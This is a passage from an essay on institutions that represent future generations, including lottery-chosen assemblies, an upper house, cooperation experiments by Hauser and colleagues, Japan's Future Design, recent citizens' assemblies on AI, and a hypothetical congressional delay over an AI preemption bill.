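John and MacAskill propose a "futures assembly" of citizens, chosen by lottery, to advise the national government on behalf of future generations. Its 50 to 250 members would each serve for about two years, on roughly a legislator's salary. They would set their own agenda and summon experts. The lottery would free them from elections and fundraising, which give politicians reasons to think only as far ahead as the next campaign.

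The government could ignore the assembly's advice, but John and MacAskill think doing so would damage its reputation, because the assembly's members would resemble the population. They cite the 100-member assembly that Ireland set up in 2016, whose deliberations led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion. That is encouraging, but many living voters cared deeply about abortion and could punish politicians who did nothing, which future people cannot do.

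For the longer term, John and MacAskill propose an upper house devoted entirely to future generations. Every law would need the consent of both houses. A lottery would select the members, perhaps with some places for experts. Members would pursue measurable long-term targets, which they would set together with an independent research body.

Upper house members' pensions would depend on how things turned out. For example, the pension of someone who served in 2030 might be set in 2060, based on whether the targets had been met or on what the upper house of 2060 thought of her work. The members of 2060 would know that a later house would judge them too, so in theory each house would have an incentive to look ahead. There would have to be an age limit so that members would probably live long enough to collect.

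The second method of setting pensions rewards members for being popular in 2060, but they could be popular without having served people well, particularly if they helped to shape what those people value. Measurable targets avoid this problem but are likely to miss harms that nobody foresaw in 2030. John and MacAskill call the upper house speculative and would start with weaker reforms, because they take the abolition of the Israeli and Hungarian offices as a sign that powerful institutions for the future don't yet survive changes of government.

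The political scientist Michael MacKenzie proposes a general-purpose chamber chosen by lot in *Institutions for Future Generations* (2016), edited by González-Ricoy and Gosseries. The editors place it among institutions that would benefit future people without being designed for that purpose. *A Randomly Selected Chamber* suggests that such a body could benefit from its diversity, better deliberation, humility and a longer perspective. Because its remit is general, nobody has to decide beforehand what future people need. However, its members would speak for living citizens, and nothing would oblige them to consider future generations.

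Voters cannot remove a member who was chosen by lottery. *A Randomly Selected Chamber* treats this as one of the main challenges, along with getting people to take part and protecting members' independence. A common reply is to keep an elected chamber as well. *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition* (2020) defends this combination as a compromise, because elections let people act politically and hold their representatives to account but conflict with political equality. Bouricius, a former member of the Vermont House of Representatives, argues in *Why Hybrid Bicameralism Is Not Right for Sortition* (2018) that pairing the two chambers creates structural problems.

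Interest groups can't buy influence over members before the draw because nobody knows who will be chosen. After the draw, lobbyists can approach them, and inexperienced members may depend heavily on the staff and experts around them. The high salaries and short terms that John and MacAskill propose should help, though short terms also mean that members leave soon after learning the job. Fishkin (2018), in *Random Assemblies for Lawmaking?*, is sceptical about a full-time random chamber and sees advantages in convening a random sample briefly for particular tasks. This seems the better choice for AI, because a short assembly on one bill gives lobbyists less time and does not require citizens to become professional politicians.

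Members would also disagree about the future. One might have a son with an incurable disease and want faster research, while another might fear that nobody will be able to control the AI systems that do it. Their vote would express the considered opinion of a cross-section of living people, which is valuable but isn't the opinion of future people.

### Experiments on voting for later groups

All these schemes depend on living people being willing to give something up for strangers who come later. Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues tested this with a game in *Cooperating with the future* (2014).

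Five players formed a "generation" and shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next five players. If they took more, it stayed empty and all later groups got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another one, so a game lasted five generations on average. Players who held back gained nothing from it, because strangers in later groups received the whole benefit.

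In the first version, everyone took what they wanted. About 68% of players took 10 units or fewer, which was their fair share. But of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only four had refilled, and none survived to the fourth generation.

In the second version, each player voted for an amount and everyone received the median, the middle of the five votes. All 20 pools survived in every generation.

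Arithmetic explains most of the difference, if we assume that cooperative players always choose 10 and selfish players always choose 20. Without voting, one selfish player among five is enough to destroy the pool, because 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 20 = 60. If each player has a 68% chance of being cooperative, the chance that all five are cooperative is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. With voting, three cooperative players out of five are enough, and the chance of getting at least three is about 81%. The share of cooperative players also rose to 88% when people could vote, which raises the chance of a cooperative majority to about 99%. Hauser and colleagues think that some players want to be generous only if others can't take advantage of them, and that a binding vote reassures them.

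Voting worked much less well when it bound only three of the five players and the other two could take what they liked. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84% of pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three players.

Voting still worked when players did not know exactly how much they could safely take. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) set the limit at 40 units but told some groups only that it was between 30 and 50. This uncertainty makes the game a little more like decisions about AI, where nobody knows how much caution is enough.

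### Speaking as someone from the future

Researchers in Japan have tried including an imaginary future person in group decisions. Their programme, Future Design, began in 2015 and is described by Tatsuyoshi Saijo, one of its founders, in the collection by Tasaki and Kameyama. In a 2017 experiment by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, groups of three had up to ten minutes to choose between $36 and $27 and agree how to divide the money. If a group took the $36, both amounts fell by $9 for the next group, to $27 and $18, but if it took the $27, the amounts stayed the same.

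Only 28% of groups took the smaller sum. The researchers then randomly picked one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of future generations, and the figure rose to 60%. This is a large effect for such a simple change, though 40% of groups still left the next group worse off. Some people may also have become more generous because the instructions made it obvious what the experimenters hoped to see.

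Several Japanese local governments now use a version of this method. Residents imagine that they have travelled by time machine to a year such as 2050 without ageing. They describe life in that year, work out how it came about and send advice back to the present. Saijo reports that groups who plan from the present tend to treat today's problems as if they were the future's. The mayor of Yahaba declared it a Future Design town in 2018, and the town used the method to write its comprehensive plan. Japan's Ministry of Finance formed a Future Design team in 2022.

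### From the laboratory to a legislature

The experiments give good evidence that many people will accept a small loss for strangers who come after them, and that a rule binding everyone makes this easier. Their implications for legislatures are less clear.

The players in Hauser's game voted directly on how much to take. Legislators vote on behalf of other people, and Balmford and colleagues cite research in which elected representatives made cooperation worse. The players also faced no parties, lobbyists or campaign against them. The maximum bonus in Balmford's version was $1, whereas an AI law may cost a company billions of dollars or delay a treatment that a voter needs.

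The experiments also compared voting with a weak alternative, in which everyone decides for themselves. As the economist Zach Groff notes, they show that elections help compared with that. They don't show that a randomly selected chamber or a right to delay decisions would do better than an ordinary parliament.

The most important difference for AI is that the players knew what would help the next group. Taking fewer units was always better for that group, and taking too many was always disastrous. Legislators who vote on an AI bill disagree about whether caution helps later generations at all, and being generous doesn't resolve that disagreement. Participants who speak for imaginary future people can disagree in a similar way. One who speaks for 2050 may demand a moratorium, and another faster research.

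The failure of partly binding votes may apply more readily to AI. A country that votes to slow AI down while others race ahead is like the three players who were bound when the other two were not. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, are more hopeful. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that laboratories and governments would prefer a shared slowdown to a race if each could be sure the others would keep to it. They think this requires checks on what developers are doing and a witness all sides find credible, and they propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and national governments.

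### Citizens' assemblies on AI in 2025 and 2026

Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025 to discuss AI. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organized the meetings with the University of Geneva and describes them in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people aged 16 or over. 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 said they were willing and able to attend all four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 of these volunteers, to bring the group close to the wider population in age, sex, education and political views. The group was fairly balanced, with 21 men and 19 women and political positions across the whole spectrum. But the volunteers were only about 2.5% of the people invited, and a lottery can't fully correct for whatever made them volunteer.

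The members heard from experts and from two members of the Swiss parliament, then agreed on 20 proposals. These included a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

None of the members had the job of speaking for future people. They asked politicians to anticipate changes and to protect the young from becoming dependent on AI, but they dealt mainly with work, education, copyright and crime in the near future. Nobody in government had promised to respond. The organizers offered the proposals as a basis for further discussion and planned to publicize them.

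Members liked AI more at the end than at the beginning. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated. But an AI research centre had organized the event, helped pay for it and supplied the main expert, so its outlook may also have influenced them. The members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

Elsewhere, assemblies have been proposed more often than held. An Irish parliamentary committee's first interim report made 85 recommendations, including a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, and its vice chair, James Geoghegan, was still urging the government to act (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Britain, a group of stakeholders who met to discuss AI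 recommended a permanent citizens' assembly on the subject, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

About 65 Brussels residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 to advise the regional government on responsible and sustainable digital technology. The topic is broader than AI. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) describes it as a digital transition that is sustainable, fair and open to everyone. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants similar deliberation to inform international talks.

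These assemblies could easily ask a few members to argue as people living in 2060. The Japanese results suggest that this would affect the discussion, and trying it would not require constitutional change.

### A vote on overriding state AI laws

The FRONTIER Act's override clause is a useful test. Suppose that in March 2027 Congress is about to pass a bill that, like the Act, imposes federal safety duties on AI developers and stops states from adding their own. Suppose also that the United States has already adopted Ekeli's rule, which would probably have required a constitutional amendment.

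A third of the House, 145 members, demands a delay, arguing that the override would replace strong protections in California and New York with a weaker national rule. This delays the bill about 22 months, until the Congress elected in November 2028 meets in January 2029.

Supporters of the bill reply that a later Congress could repeal the override as easily as any other law. This is a good reply, so the 145 members have to show that something harmful and hard to reverse could happen before a repeal. If 44 members challenge the delay, the Supreme Court has to decide whether the danger is plausible.

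State laws stay in force during the delay, as the 145 members want. But the delay also postpones the federal duties, including the yearly audits, and the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend a dangerous model. A different third of the House could have used the same right to delay the bill for 22 months because they worried that those duties would slow the search for cures.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on how long the danger lasts. Say the bill in its present form would cut the yearly risk of catastrophe by *a* percentage points, and a better bill, passed after a delay of *D* years, would cut it by *b*. If the danger lasts for *H* years from now, waiting prevents more risk when

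*b* × (*H* − *D*) > *a* × *H*, or *H* > *bD* / (*b* − *a*)

If *a* is 1 and *b* is 1.5, both invented values, and the delay is 1.83 years, waiting is worthwhile only if *H* is more than 5.5 years. If most of the danger falls within the next three years, as Christiano fears, waiting is a mistake even though it produces a much better law.

Congress could also pass the bill now and improve it in 2029, which would be better than either option as long as the first version is easy to amend. The right to delay is therefore most useful as a threat. To avoid a 22-month wait, the majority might agree to let stronger state laws stand, or to make the override expire after three years, in return for passing the safety duties immediately.

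A randomly selected assembly could be quicker. Congress might ask 150 citizens to consider the override and report by September 2027. A third of them could argue as Americans living in 2060, some mainly concerned with medicine, some with safety and some with their right to make their own laws. The whole assembly would hear from developers, patients, state officials and safety researchers.

The members could sensibly decide whether a national rule should set a minimum or a maximum, and when it should expire, but they would be less able to judge whether a particular model might evade its developer's controls. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* makes a similar distinction. It argues that assemblies can develop norms about safety and responsibility but usually lack the specialized knowledge to diagnose technical problems, and that giving them the necessary information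 could be dangerous.

If the assembly were only advisory, Congress could disregard its advice and pass the original bill. Requiring Congress to publish a detailed reply within 60 days would make that more embarrassing. John and MacAskill's upper house could block the bill, and voters who wanted the federal protections could not remove the members responsible.

Much can change in AI even in six months. Landemore and Tang recount that on 12 September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower improvement of AI models, and the head of OpenAI agreed within hours. An assembly that had spent the summer debating how to restrain unwilling companies would have had to start again.

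AI could speed up the procedure. Programs can already summarize the views of many people, and some researchers have proposed simulating citizens' assemblies. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think such tools can help people discover what they have in common, but warn against letting them make binding decisions. The warning applies especially to a simulated citizen of 2060, because her opinions would come from a model built in 2027, possibly by a company that the bill would regulate.

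A better way to save time is to hold the assembly after the vote. Congress could pass the bill at once with a two-year expiry date, convene the assembly before then, and require a fresh vote once the assembly had reported. This wouldn't work for an irreversible decision, such as allowing a company to publish a dangerous model for anyone to copy. The assembly would then have to meet first, even if that delayed any benefits from the model by six months.
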